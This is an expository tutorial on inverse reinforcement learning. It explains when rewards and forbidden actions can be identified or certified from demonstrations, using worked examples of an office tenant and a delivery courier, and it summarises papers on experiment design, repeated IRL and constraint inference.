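The best guarantees for noisy demonstrators have recently improved. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, fit the weights with the entropy-regularised model, and measure how well the fitted model predicts whole sequences of behaviour. Earlier bounds on the error for this kind of method were proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations. Their bound is proportional to 1/*n*, so a hundred times as many demonstrations reduce the guaranteed error by a factor of about 100 rather than 10. The squared error in the weights falls at the same rate. If actions have deterministic effects and the model is correct, no method can improve on that rate for the weights by more than a logarithmic factor.

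The theorem requires that any change in the weights would change behaviour. If some changes would not, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the analysis still applies to the directions that would. In the kitchen example, the estimate of 0.9*c* − *e* then becomes more precise with every batch of evenings, but the division between *c* and *e* remains as uncertain as it was after the first batch.

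Another way to get a guarantee is to choose one reward by a fixed rule and study how fast the estimate converges to it. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for a least-squares rule. The chosen reward is the one the rule would pick with unlimited data, and it may differ from the demonstrator's.

### Why a prior can't fill the gap

A Bayesian analyst starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every reward, and updates it on the data. For any two rewards *R* and *R*′, the rule is

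new odds of *R* against *R*′ = old odds × (probability of the data under *R* / probability of the data under *R*′).

If two rewards predict the same behaviour, their likelihood ratio is 1 and the data don't change the odds between them. Within a set of such rewards, the updated probabilities are the prior probabilities, all multiplied by the same factor to account for the rewards the data ruled out. Statisticians say the likelihood is flat over this set.

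Two analysts watch Mara move to office 2. Before she moves, one thinks that *r*₁ and *r*₂ are each equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1. The other thinks every difference *r*₂ − *r*₁ between −2 and 2 is equally likely. After she moves, both rule out negative differences. Her move has probability 1 under every positive difference, so neither analyst learns anything further from it.

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
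|---|---|---|
| Chance that the difference exceeds 1, before watching | 12.5% | 25% |
| The same chance after one move | 25% | 50% |
| The same chance after 1,000 identical moves | 25% | 50% |

Both priors seem neutral, yet the analysts will always disagree by a factor of two. Such disagreement also persists when choices are noisy. For every assignment of values to the states, Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward that produces exactly the observed policy, so all of these rewards give any record the same probability.

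Averages over the feasible set can still help with prediction, as the later discussion of reward centroids explains, but a narrow posterior is not evidence that the data are informative. A simple check is to repeat the calculation with a different prior. If the result changes, and more data of the same kind don't make the two results converge, the result comes from the prior.

### A fee for switching offices

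Suppose the landlord charges a known fee *f* whenever Mara switches. If she starts in office 1 and switches, she pays *f* this month and gains *r*₂ − *r*₁ in every later month. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weights on the later months sum to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so switching is worthwhile if 9(*r*₂ − *r*₁) ≥ *f*. The difference *r*₂ − *r*₁ is therefore at least *f*/9 if she switches and at most *f*/9 if she stays.

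| Task | What she does | What it shows | Range of *r*₂ − *r*₁ so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | Switches | At least 0 | 0 to 2 |
| Fee of 9 | Stays | At most 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Fee of 4.5 | Switches | At least 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |

The two choices with a fee have cut the range from 0–2 to a quarter of that width, which no number of free moves could have done. A choice with a fee of 6.75 would halve it again, and eight further halvings would bring it down to about 0.001. The fees have to be well chosen. Nobody with rewards between −1 and 1 would pay more than 18, so Mara's refusal of a fee of 20 would not narrow the range.

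The two Bayesian analysts' expected differences also move closer together, from 0.67 and 1 after the free move to 0.73 and 0.75 after the two fees.

Charging Mara a known fee to move limits the possible scale of her rewards, because doubling both rewards can make her willing to pay the fee but doesn't change what she does when moving is free. If the fees were €900 and €450, and a euro always matters equally to her, office 2 is worth between €50 and €100 a month more to her than office 1. This range answers the landlord's question about how much more she would pay, which depended on the analyst's choice of rule when her moves were free.

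Whatever the fee, we can't tell from these choices whether she likes either office, because adding the same amount to both rewards leaves every one of them unchanged. If the difference is between 0.5 and 1, *r*₁ could still be anything from −1 to 0.5.

The bounds depend on the discount factor. An analyst who used 0.89 would multiply the difference by about 8.1 instead of 9, and would conclude from the fee of 4.5 that the difference is at least 0.556. This bound would be false if the difference were really 0.53. Mistaken choices also affect the bounds. If Mara had paid the fee of 9 by mistake, the range would have become 1 to 2, and every later halving would have searched the wrong half. Offering the same fee several times would guard against this.

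### Choosing the tasks

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generalized this idea. They distinguish two reasons why we can't identify a reward. *Representational* unidentifiability arises because adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change behaviour in any environment. They consider this superficial, like a choice between dollars and cents. *Experimental* unidentifiability arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in those observed so far. Observing behaviour in new environments can remove it, because a reward fits all the observations only if it is in the feasible set for every environment.

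In one example, a walker in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, but if the path passes through another square *y*, then *y* may be rewarding too. The experimenter can add walls so that *x* is at least eleven steps away and *y* at most four. If the walker now goes to *y*, *y* must be rewarding, and the distances limit how much more rewarding *x* can be than *y*.

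Suppose the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, and that rewards depend only on the state. Amin and Singh show how to find all the rewards to within *ε*, after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. The experimenter first finds the best state by running a knockout tournament, in which the demonstrator chooses between the two states in each pair. A similar tournament finds the worst. For every other state, the demonstrator then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until she is indifferent, and those odds give the state's reward, which a simple ranking could not determine.

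One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with log(*d*/*ε*), where *d* is the number of states and *ε* is the error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to adjust the odds.

Amin and Singh acknowledge that no real experimenter has so much control. When the experimenter can only choose from a limited list of environments, they propose a greedy rule that always picks the one that would shrink the feasible set the most in the worst case. They prove that this rule does nearly as well as the best possible plan if it can use more environments by a logarithmic factor.

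In a simulation, each maze had 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The experimenter could move only the walls. The error is the largest mistake in the estimated reward of any square.

| Method | Mazes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | Above 5 |
| Random mazes, better of two kinds | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 16 | 0.97 |
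| Greedy choice | 25 | 0.27 |

The random mazes seemed to stop helping after a while, perhaps because one random maze gives much the same information as another. These figures also depend on a maximum-margin rule that picks one reward from the set and on a demonstrator who never makes mistakes.

### Tasks that arrive by themselves

A household robot can't redesign the house to find out what its owner wants. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that faces one task after another on a person's behalf. In each task, the reward is the sum of a known part that belongs to the task and an unknown part that the person brings to every task. For a self-driving car, the known part might be a reward for completing a parallel park, and the unknown part would include not boxing in the neighbours. The switching fee is a known part of this kind. (Known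 rewards can also help to reveal constraints, as discussed later.)

If the agent may choose the tasks, the number of demonstrations needed grows only with log(1/*ε*) and does not depend on the number of states. The method runs the search with switching fees for every state at once.

If the tasks come in any order, even the worst possible one, the agent acts on its best guess, and the person demonstrates only when the agent's policy loses more than *ε*. Amin and colleagues bound the total number of such mistakes. Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in *d* dimensions, that contains the person's true reward, and acts on the reward at its centre. After a mistake, the demonstration rules out everything on one side of a cut through the centre, and the algorithm draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. The number of mistakes is at most

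2*d*(*d* + 1) log(4√*d*/*ε*).

With ten unknown rewards and a tolerated loss of 0.1 points per step, this bound is about 1,065 mistakes, whether the agent faces two thousand tasks or two million. The paper also proves that any algorithm must, in the worst case, make a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* log(1/*ε*).

An agent may stop making mistakes because it has faced no new tasks, without having learned what the person wants. If the same task comes up every day, the agent can copy the first demonstration and never err again, while the feasible set stays as large as it was after day one. Amin and colleagues show that the centre of the ellipsoid is close to the true reward only once no possible task could cause another mistake.

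### Two degrees of patience

With noisy choices, two tasks can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues consider two demonstrators with the same reward but different discount factors, or in environments where actions have different effects. Each policy gives a formula for the reward that contains one unknown value per state. Because the reward is the same, the analyst can set the two formulas equal. With *n* states and *k* actions, this gives *nk* linear equations in 2*n* unknown values. The equations determine the reward up to a constant if the two settings differ enough to determine the unknown values up to a constant. Cao and colleagues assume that the noise level is known, which fixes the reward's scale. If the equations have no solution, no single reward explains both policies, and one of the assumptions is wrong.

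In the kitchen example, with a noise level of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, Mara washes up on 80% of evenings, so 0.9*c* − *e* = 1.39. If her building is put up for sale and every night there is a one-in-three chance that she has to leave for good, a point tomorrow is worth only 0.9 × ⅔ = 0.6 points today. If she now washes up on 62% of evenings, 0.6*c* − *e* = 0.49. Subtracting this equation from the first gives 0.3*c* = 0.9, so *c* = 3 and *e* = 1.31. If she washed up only because she enjoyed scrubbing, the rate would have stayed at 80%.

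*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three demonstrators. It also shows that the reward can be identified from two demonstrators who differ only in patience under the same condition as from a single demonstrator whose reward is known not to depend on the action.

If the two settings are too similar, sampling error can hide the difference between them. If the second discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.6, Mara would wash up on about 79.6% of evenings, compared with 80% in the first setting. The equations would still have a unique solution, but an observer would need more than 50,000 evenings in each setting for the difference to typically exceed the 95% margin of error. With a discount factor of 0.6, about 50 evenings in each would be enough.

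An earlier paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives a more worrying example. In its two environments, actions have almost no effect on what happens next. The formal condition for identifying the reward holds as long as the effect is not exactly zero. But when the effect is small, both demonstrators are nearly optimal under a badly wrong reward, and a policy trained on that reward does poorly in a new environment. Data can therefore pass a yes-or-no test for identifiability and still be useless in practice, so an analyst should also check how much the inferred reward would change if the observed frequencies were slightly different.

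Choosing the environments well helps with both problems. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), the learner chooses an environment from a list for each new demonstration. It first cycles through the whole list until its estimate is reliable, then chooses the environment where a demonstration should be most informative. With as little as a fifth of the demonstrations, it learned a reward that transferred as well as those learned by the other methods tested. After *n* demonstrations, the error across the listed environments is on the order of 1/*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the list's length. For an environment not on the list, the error falls at the same rate, but only down to a bias that more demonstrations from the list cannot remove.

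## Certifying forbidden actions when the reward is known

Sometimes an observer knows the reward but not the rules. For example, an observer may know that a courier wants to deliver quickly, but not which streets she has to avoid.

Suppose four routes lead to a customer, taking 10, 12, 15 and 20 minutes, and a courier takes the 15-minute one. She knows all four routes and which ones the rules allow, and she cares only about time. She would have taken a faster route if one were allowed, so the 10-minute and 12-minute routes must be forbidden. The 15-minute route must be allowed, because she used it. She would have passed over the 20-minute route whether or not it was allowed, so her choice doesn't show whether it is.

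If the demonstrator is optimal, any option with a higher reward than the one she chose must break a constraint. Four routes allow 16 possible sets of prohibitions, and this one delivery rules out all but two. Both forbid the 10 and the 12, and one also forbids the 20.

The inference fails if the courier does not know about the 10-minute route, just as Mara may have overlooked a jam. It also fails if the courier has an undisclosed preference for quiet streets. The next section covers such unknown rewards. If she takes the 12-minute route next week, no fixed set of prohibitions explains both trips, so the feasible set is empty. Roadworks may have closed that route during the first trip.

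### A courier who is sometimes slow

Few people always find the best option. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) allow for this by assuming that a demonstration is at most a fraction *δ* worse than the best permitted alternative. If the courier took 15 minutes, the best permitted route takes at least 15/(1 + *δ*) minutes, and any route faster than that must be forbidden.

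| How much slower than the best permitted route she may be | Shortest possible time for that route | Certified forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 minutes | 10 and 12 |
| 30% | 11.5 minutes | 10 |
| 60% | 9.4 minutes | None |

We can no longer certify that the 12-minute route is forbidden once the allowance reaches 25%, or that the 10-minute route is forbidden once it reaches 50%. Under the softmax rule we could never certify either, because a courier permitted to use the 10-minute route still has some chance of taking the 15-minute one.

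To avoid losing so much, Chou and colleagues also try replacing certificates with probabilities. In one experiment, people steered a simulated car around an obstacle. The researchers treated any path with a cost below 90% of that of the person's own path as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability that a path was unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0. By this rule, a 14-minute route that our courier passed over would be forbidden with probability two thirds. That number depends on an assumption about how people err, and the inferred obstacle was less accurate in the car experiment than in the others.

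### How many prohibitions we can certify

Watching the same delivery again won't certify any more routes as forbidden, but watching other deliveries could, because the routes may rank differently on them. Still, we can certify a forbidden route only if, on some delivery, it would earn a higher reward than every permitted route.

To prove this, we take a forbidden route that is never faster than the fastest permitted one and remove it from the true list of prohibitions. The best permitted time stays the same on every delivery, so the courier's choices are still optimal and the shorter list explains them as well as the true list does. The route is therefore unresolved, because the true list forbids it but the shorter list permits it. Conversely, if we observe a delivery on which the forbidden route would have been the fastest, the courier chose a slower one, so no list that permits the forbidden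 route can explain that choice.

We therefore cannot certify some prohibitions, however many deliveries we watch. Suppose the courier minimises a weighted sum of time and tolls, and deliveries differ only in how many minutes a euro is worth. She may take a 10-minute route that costs €4 or a 14-minute route that is free. A forbidden third route takes 12 minutes and costs €2. At any exchange rate, its total is the average of the other two, so it is never lower than both. If its toll were €1, we could certify the prohibition from a delivery on which a euro is worth one minute, since the totals would then be 14, 14 and 13 minutes.

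Suppose there are *m* forbidden routes and *q* permitted ones, all ranked in random order for each delivery. A given forbidden route ranks ahead of all *q* permitted routes with probability 1/(*q* + 1), so one delivery certifies *m*/(*q* + 1) forbidden routes on average.

| Forbidden routes | Permitted routes | Average certified by one delivery | Deliveries needed to certify 95% on average |
|---|---|---|---|
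| 10 | 10 | 0.91 | 32 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 302 |

A courier with many good permitted options rarely has a reason to want a forbidden one, so we can learn little from her choices about what is forbidden. With real deliveries, we could certify fewer routes as forbidden than the table suggests, because a route that is slow one day is usually slow the next.

### Routes that share parts

Rules usually apply to parts of a route, such as a bridge, and many routes may use the same part. Suppose the courier rejects two faster routes, one that uses a bridge and a tunnel and another that uses the same bridge and a gate. Each route must contain at least one forbidden part, but we don't know which.

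Three parts give eight possible sets of prohibitions. Forbidding nothing, only the tunnel or only the gate would leave a faster route open, so five sets remain:

| Forbidden parts | Fits after the first delivery | Fits after we see her use the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Yes | Yes |
| Bridge and tunnel | Yes | No |
| Bridge and gate | Yes | Yes |
| Bridge, tunnel and gate | Yes | No |
| Tunnel and gate | Yes | No |

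After the first delivery, we can certify that both routes are forbidden, but not that any particular part is. The bridge appears in four of the five sets and is the only part that could explain both forbidden routes by itself, but it may still be open if the tunnel and the gate are both closed.

Now suppose we see the courier use the tunnel on another delivery. The tunnel is therefore permitted, so the bridge must be the forbidden part of the first route. We still can't tell whether the gate is forbidden. If we had seen her use the bridge instead, we could have certified both the tunnel and the gate as forbidden.

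In general, we can certify that a part is forbidden only if some faster route uses it and otherwise uses only parts we know to be permitted. If every faster route through the part also contains another part that nobody has been seen using, we can explain the record by assuming that this part is permitted and all the other unused parts are forbidden. Demonstrations of permitted behaviour therefore help to certify prohibitions, because they rule out other parts as the reason a faster route was avoided.

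An observer who can choose the deliveries should therefore choose ones likely to involve the suspects. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations (2025)* describes such a method for robots. It picks the start and goal of each new demonstration to reduce uncertainty about the constraint.

### An integer program for unsafe regions

A robot moving through a room has too many possible paths to list. Chou and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the cost the demonstrator minimises, how the robot moves, and where each demonstration starts and ends. They then generate lower-cost paths by *hit-and-run sampling*, which starts from a path that satisfies the known limits, changes it by a random amount in a random direction while keeping its cost below the demonstration's, and repeats. Each of these paths must break the unknown constraint somewhere.

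The method then divides the space into cells and gives each cell a variable that is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. For each demonstration, the variables of the cells it crosses must sum to 0. For each cheaper path, they must sum to at least 1. In the courier example, these conditions are

bridge + tunnel ≥ 1, bridge + gate ≥ 1, tunnel = 0.

Finding whole-number values that satisfy a list of conditions like this is called solving an *integer program*. Each solution is one set of prohibitions that fits, but other sets may fit too, so a single solution can't certify that a cell is unsafe. Listing every solution could mean checking 2^n combinations for n cells. Chou and colleagues test one cell at a time. They require the cell to be safe and use a solver to check whether any solution remains. If none does, the cell is unsafe in every solution and is certified as unsafe. With bridge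 = 0 and tunnel = 0, the first condition fails, so the bridge is unsafe. A grid of 1,000 cells needs at most 1,000 such tests, and a computer can run them in parallel.

If we make no further assumptions, we could do the same test without a solver by looking for a higher-reward path on which every other cell has been used in a demonstration. The program becomes more useful when the analyst adds beliefs about the region, such as that neighbouring cells tend to be alike. Chou and colleagues find that such beliefs make the inferred regions more accurate, but warn that the results are no longer guaranteed.

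Paths with higher reward than the demonstration differ greatly in how much they narrow down which cells are forbidden. A path through five undemonstrated cells excludes only the possible sets of forbidden cells that contain none of the five, which are 1 in 32. A path with one undemonstrated cell excludes half. The method therefore also changes short stretches of a demonstration and leaves the rest in place, so that each new path has few undemonstrated cells. This works when rewards add up along the path, because a stretch with higher reward then raises the reward of the whole path.

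The researchers illustrate the gain on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. The demonstrator can move diagonally and takes the shortest permitted path between given cells.

| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the demonstrated paths alone | Sets that also explain the rejected shorter paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 |
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
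| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The four demonstrations cross 17 of the 25 cells, and the other eight could be safe or forbidden in 256 combinations. Only three of these combinations put a forbidden cell on every shorter path. Six of the eight cells are forbidden in all three, so they are certified as forbidden. At least one of the other two is also forbidden, but no further task can show whether it is one, the other or both, because every shorter path through one of these cells also passes through the other.

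### The outer shell

Chou and colleagues also prove that if the robot moves at most a distance Δ*x* in each time step, every state we can certify as unsafe lies within Δ*x* of the unsafe region's boundary.

The proof uses the same reasoning as the bridge. To certify that one state on a higher-reward path is forbidden, we have to know that all the other states on the path are safe, including the ones just before and after it. The robot reaches the forbidden state from a safe one in a single step, so the two are at most Δ*x* apart, and the boundary lies between them.

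Suppose a robot moves at most 10 centimetres per step and must keep off a square rug with sides of 1 metre. We can certify as forbidden at most a border 10 centimetres wide, which is 36% of the rug. The middle stays unresolved because the robot would have to step on the border to reach it, so a ban on the border alone explains why the robot stays off the rug. This might not matter for the same robot, but it might for one that takes longer steps and could reach the middle without stepping on the border.

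In continuous time, we can certify at most the boundary of the forbidden region, and often not all of it, because how much we can certify depends on what the demonstrator is minimising. If she minimises distance, we learn little about the area beside a long straight edge, because no shorter path enters that area at just one point.

Dividing space and time into pieces can also produce false certificates. If a higher-reward path crosses the unsafe region between two recorded points, the program may mark a safe cell elsewhere on the path as unsafe. In an experiment with a simulated car, this happened to a cluster of cells next to the obstacle. Chou and colleagues prove that such errors can't happen if the cells line up with the unsafe region and every cell the path crosses contains a recorded point, but their experiments enforced only the first condition. If a later demonstration uses a cell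 that the program had certified as unsafe, they drop the higher-reward path that caused the error. This corrects the map, but dropping paths automatically could also hide evidence that the demonstrator doesn't fit the behavioural model.

Assumptions about the constraint's form can extend certificates beyond the shell. In one of the 2018 experiments, a robot had to avoid slopes above a certain steepness. Because the researchers assumed that only steepness mattered, a single demonstration was enough to find the limit for the entire terrain. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) assume that the unsafe region is made up of boxes and compute all the arrangements that fit the demonstrations. If we know that the forbidden area is a single rectangle lined up with the walls, certifying two opposite corners also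 certifies the middle. But if the area is two small rugs with a gap between them, the same reasoning would falsely certify the gap.

### The advantage rule

In a Markov decision process, the analyst can compare single actions instead of whole paths. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) describe a constraint with a *cost function* and a limit on the total expected cost. The cost function gives each state and action a cost of zero or more, and a limit of zero makes the constraint hard. Their *feasible cost set* contains cost functions that explain the demonstrator's policy when the reward is known.

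The rule for membership depends on the action's advantage in reward, calculated as if there were no constraint:

| Action | Advantage in reward | Expected total cost of taking it once |
|---|---|---|
| Used by the demonstrator | Any | The same as under her policy |
| Not used | Positive | Higher than under her policy |
| Not used | Zero or negative | No higher than under her policy |

Under a hard constraint, the demonstrator's cost is zero, so an unused action with a positive advantage must violate the constraint, either directly or by leading to a later violation.

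Suppose we know that a tidy kitchen is worth 3 points to Mara and washing up takes 4 points of effort. Leaving the dishes once would save her 4 points and lose her 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, an advantage of 1.3. But she washes up every evening. If she optimises, something must forbid her to leave the dishes, and we can certify that prohibition without reading her lease. If washing up took only 1 point of effort, the advantage would be −1.7, and we couldn't tell from her behaviour whether the lease forbids leaving the dishes.

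If the limit on total cost is above zero, the constraint is soft, and a positive advantage shows only that the action would incur more cost than the demonstrator's usual choice and that she has no room left under the limit. For soft constraints, Yue and colleagues also require her policy to be deterministic.

The third row of the table is a closure rule and can't be inferred from behaviour. Yue and colleagues keep only the cost functions that penalise as few actions as possible, so an action that wouldn't have earned more reward counts as permitted. The courier's 20-minute route is therefore permitted, although a prohibition on it would fit her choice equally well. This means that an action permitted by every cost function in their set is not certified safe in the sense used here. In two of their four grid experiments, the method missed some of the real constraints because those constraints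 did not affect the demonstrator's best policy.

The paper is inconsistent about ties. Suppose a second route also takes 15 minutes and the courier never uses it. Under the informal explanation, a policy that earns the same reward along a different path must violate a constraint, so this route would be forbidden. The formal lemma treats an advantage of zero like a negative one, so it does not require forbidding the route. This is correct, since an optimal courier may have picked one of two equally good routes. The informal version would need the further assumption that she uses every optimal route at least sometimes. In a 2025 poster, Yue and colleagues changed the explanation to say that a policy with equal reward may or may not violate the constraints.

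A more serious practical difficulty is that an advantage depends on what the demonstrator would do after the deviation, often in states she never visits. Suppose a side street leads off the courier's usual 15-minute route. From its far end, where nobody has ever seen her, she could finish the trip over a bridge, for a total of 10 minutes, or by the ring road, for a total of 20.

| What she would do at the far end | Advantage of the side street | Certified forbidden |
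|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | +5 minutes | The side street |
| Take the ring road | −5 minutes | The bridge, from there |
| Unknown | Unknown | Neither alone, but at least one of them |

If we know her whole policy, we can locate a prohibition that we couldn't locate from a record of finished trips. Yue and colleagues get this information by exploring the environment and observing the demonstrator's preferred action in every state they visit. Someone with only a file of past deliveries would have to ask her for it.

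When the advantage is close to zero, a small error about the environment can reverse the conclusion, as with Mara's early train. The error bound that Yue and colleagues derive for the estimated costs therefore grows as the smallest non-zero advantage shrinks.

A simpler approach is to treat the prohibition as a penalty and add it to the reward. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that their upper bound on the samples needed is lower for penalties by a factor of 1/(1 − *γ*)², which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.9. But penalties can fail in a new environment. A penalty of 6 minutes explains why the courier avoids the 10-minute route when she can take the 15-minute one. If traffic later stretches the 15-minute route to 40 minutes and all other alternatives take even longer, a robot with the same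 penalty would take the forbidden route, while a robot that had learned an explicit prohibition would not.

### Classifiers instead of certificates

Most methods for learning constraints don't produce certificates. Liu and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which alternates between training a policy to imitate the demonstrator and updating the constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning (2025)* uses a version in which the constraint is a classifier trained to separate the states the learner visits from those the demonstrator visits. The learner then maximises the known reward while avoiding the states the classifier rejects, and the process repeats.

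A classifier gives an answer for every state, even when the evidence doesn't settle it. If the learner crosses the bridge and the tunnel and the courier uses neither, training can push the classifier to reject both, although one prohibition would explain everything. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers*, try to recover a diverse set of constraints rather than one. If one of these forbids the bridge and another permits it, the bridge's status is unresolved. But even if a hundred forbid it, the method could have missed one that permits it.

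*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) introduces CF-KKT, a method that trains a neural network using the same inference as the courier example. "CF" stands for counterfactual, and the KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions describe the best choice under a constraint. Roughly, if a small change to the demonstrator's path would increase her reward, some constraint must be blocking that change.

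CF-KKT uses only demonstrations that respect the constraint. It first trains a model of how the robot moves. It takes 24-step stretches from the demonstrations, randomly changes the actions and simulates the results. It adds an estimate of the future reward from the final state, to avoid favouring actions that increase reward now but reduce it by more later. If the changed version has a higher reward than the original, the method treats it as unsafe. The network learns from these simulated stretches and from the KKT conditions on the real demonstrations.

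Zhang and colleagues prove that a stretch with a higher total must violate the constraint at some step if the demonstrator is optimal and the model and the estimate of future reward are exact. In practice, none of these conditions holds exactly. The training also goes beyond the theorem, because it raises the average unsafety score over the whole stretch when the theorem guarantees only one violation. To see how much this matters, the researchers compared the selected stretches with the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks. They also counted violations by robots trained with constraints learned by CF-KKT and by ICSDICE, an earlier method that needs additional data, which may include unsafe behaviour.

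| Task and what the constraint limits | Selected stretches with a violation | States in them that violate | Violations per 1,000 steps, CF-KKT | Violations per 1,000 steps, ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 100% | 85% | 2.8 | 87.5 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 100% | 100% | 15.3 | 82.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 92% | 75% | 17.6 | 110.6 |
| Cheetah, position | 95% | 87% | 54.3 | 83.0 |
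| Walker, forward speed | 100% | 97% | 74.3 | 170.1 |

The core inference still works well with the approximations, and CF-KKT reduces violations by 35% to 97%. But in the hopper task, 8% of the selected stretches contained no violation, and a quarter of the states in the selected stretches were safe, so some certificates would have been false.

The method also did well in four mazes with hidden obstacles. The researchers measured the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe regions, divided by their combined area, so 1 is perfect. CF-KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. For every method, they marked the 15% of positions with the highest scores as unsafe, so the comparison tests the region's location, not its size. Robots that planned with CF-KKT's maps spent between 4% and 9% of their time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Some of that time was due to steering,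 since even robots with the true map cut corners in three of the mazes.

If the analyst already knows the form of the constraint, the problem can reduce to finding one number. The cheetah had to stay to one side of a line at −3, and a related method by the same researchers estimated the line at −2.98 from a single demonstration. For an ant with the same rule, the estimate was −2.05. Zhang and colleagues link the larger error to demonstrations that fit the optimality conditions less well.

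The network's boundary between safe and unsafe moves depends on how the two kinds of evidence combine. When the researchers trained it only on the simulated stretches, it rejected every move in a separate test set in all five robot tasks. When they trained it only on the KKT conditions, it accepted too many moves in four of the five. Training on both brought the share of accepted moves closer to the true share on average, though not close in every task. In the hopper task, 45% of the test moves were permitted and the network accepted 24%, so it must have rejected at least 47% of the permitted ones.

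## What can be certified when the reward is unknown

An observer who doesn't know that the courier cares only about time can explain her 15-minute trip without assuming that anything is forbidden. She may dislike the 10-minute and 12-minute routes, perhaps because they are hilly.

If any reward is possible, no record of choices can certify any prohibition. Suppose every route is permitted and the courier values them all equally, so that any choice she makes is optimal. If complete indifference seems implausible, suppose instead that she took the route she liked best on every delivery. Neither explanation includes a prohibition, so no action is forbidden in every member of the feasible set, however many deliveries we watch.

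We can still certify that the 15-minute route is safe. If she obeys the rules, any route she takes is permitted, whatever she wants.

### Dislike, prohibition and inability

Noisy choices also don't show whether someone avoids an option because they dislike it or because a rule limits it. Suppose Mara's employer lets her work from home on at most 75% of days, and a day at home is worth 2 points more to her than a day at the office. Under the entropy-regularised model with a noise level of 1, she would work from home on 88% of days without the limit, so she uses her full 75%. She would also work from home on 75% of days if there were no limit and she preferred home by only 1.10 points. The limit therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 0.90 points for each day at home. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour,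 2023) proves that such a penalty exists for any limits on average behaviour, if the demonstrator follows this kind of noisy model and some policy keeps strictly within the limits.

People also leave actions unused because they can't perform them. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies demonstrators whose actions are restricted in ways the robot may not know about. A robot that mistakes these restrictions for preferences or rules will copy limitations it doesn't have.

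Some methods try to infer rewards and prohibitions together. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) simulates walkers who cross a small grid and may not step on water. Some prefer grass and others prefer rocks. The method sorts 20 unlabelled walks into two groups and fits a reward to each. It then forbids the unvisited cell whose prohibition makes the recorded walks most probable, and repeats this until the improvement is small. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several safe cells that no walker had visited.

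This error is built into the method. Forbidding any unvisited cell that a walker could have crossed leaves fewer possible walks, which makes each recorded walk more probable. The fit therefore improves even if the walkers just had no reason to enter that cell.

### Certificates from bounds on the reward

If we don't know the reward but can bound it, we can certify that an action is forbidden when its lowest possible gain in reward over the demonstrated action is positive.

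Suppose we can estimate each route's value to the courier from its travel time, to within *w* minutes. The 10-minute route is 5 minutes faster than the 15-minute route she took. At worst, she likes the 10-minute route *w* minutes less than its time suggests and the 15-minute route *w* minutes more, so the lowest possible gain from switching is 5 − 2*w*. This is positive if *w* is below 2.5. For the 12-minute route, the lowest gain is 3 − 2*w*, which is positive if *w* is below 1.5.

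| Uncertainty about each route, *w* | Lowest gain, 10-minute route | Lowest gain, 12-minute route | Certified forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 5 | 3 | Both |
| 1 minute | 3 | 1 | Both |
| 2 minutes | 1 | −1 | 10-minute route |
| 3 minutes | −1 | −3 | None |

The table assumes that the errors for different routes are unrelated. But if every route starts on the same noisy street, her dislike of that street cancels out of the comparison. So we should bound the difference between the routes directly, with the kind of linear program used for the two offices, rather than combining separate bounds on each route.

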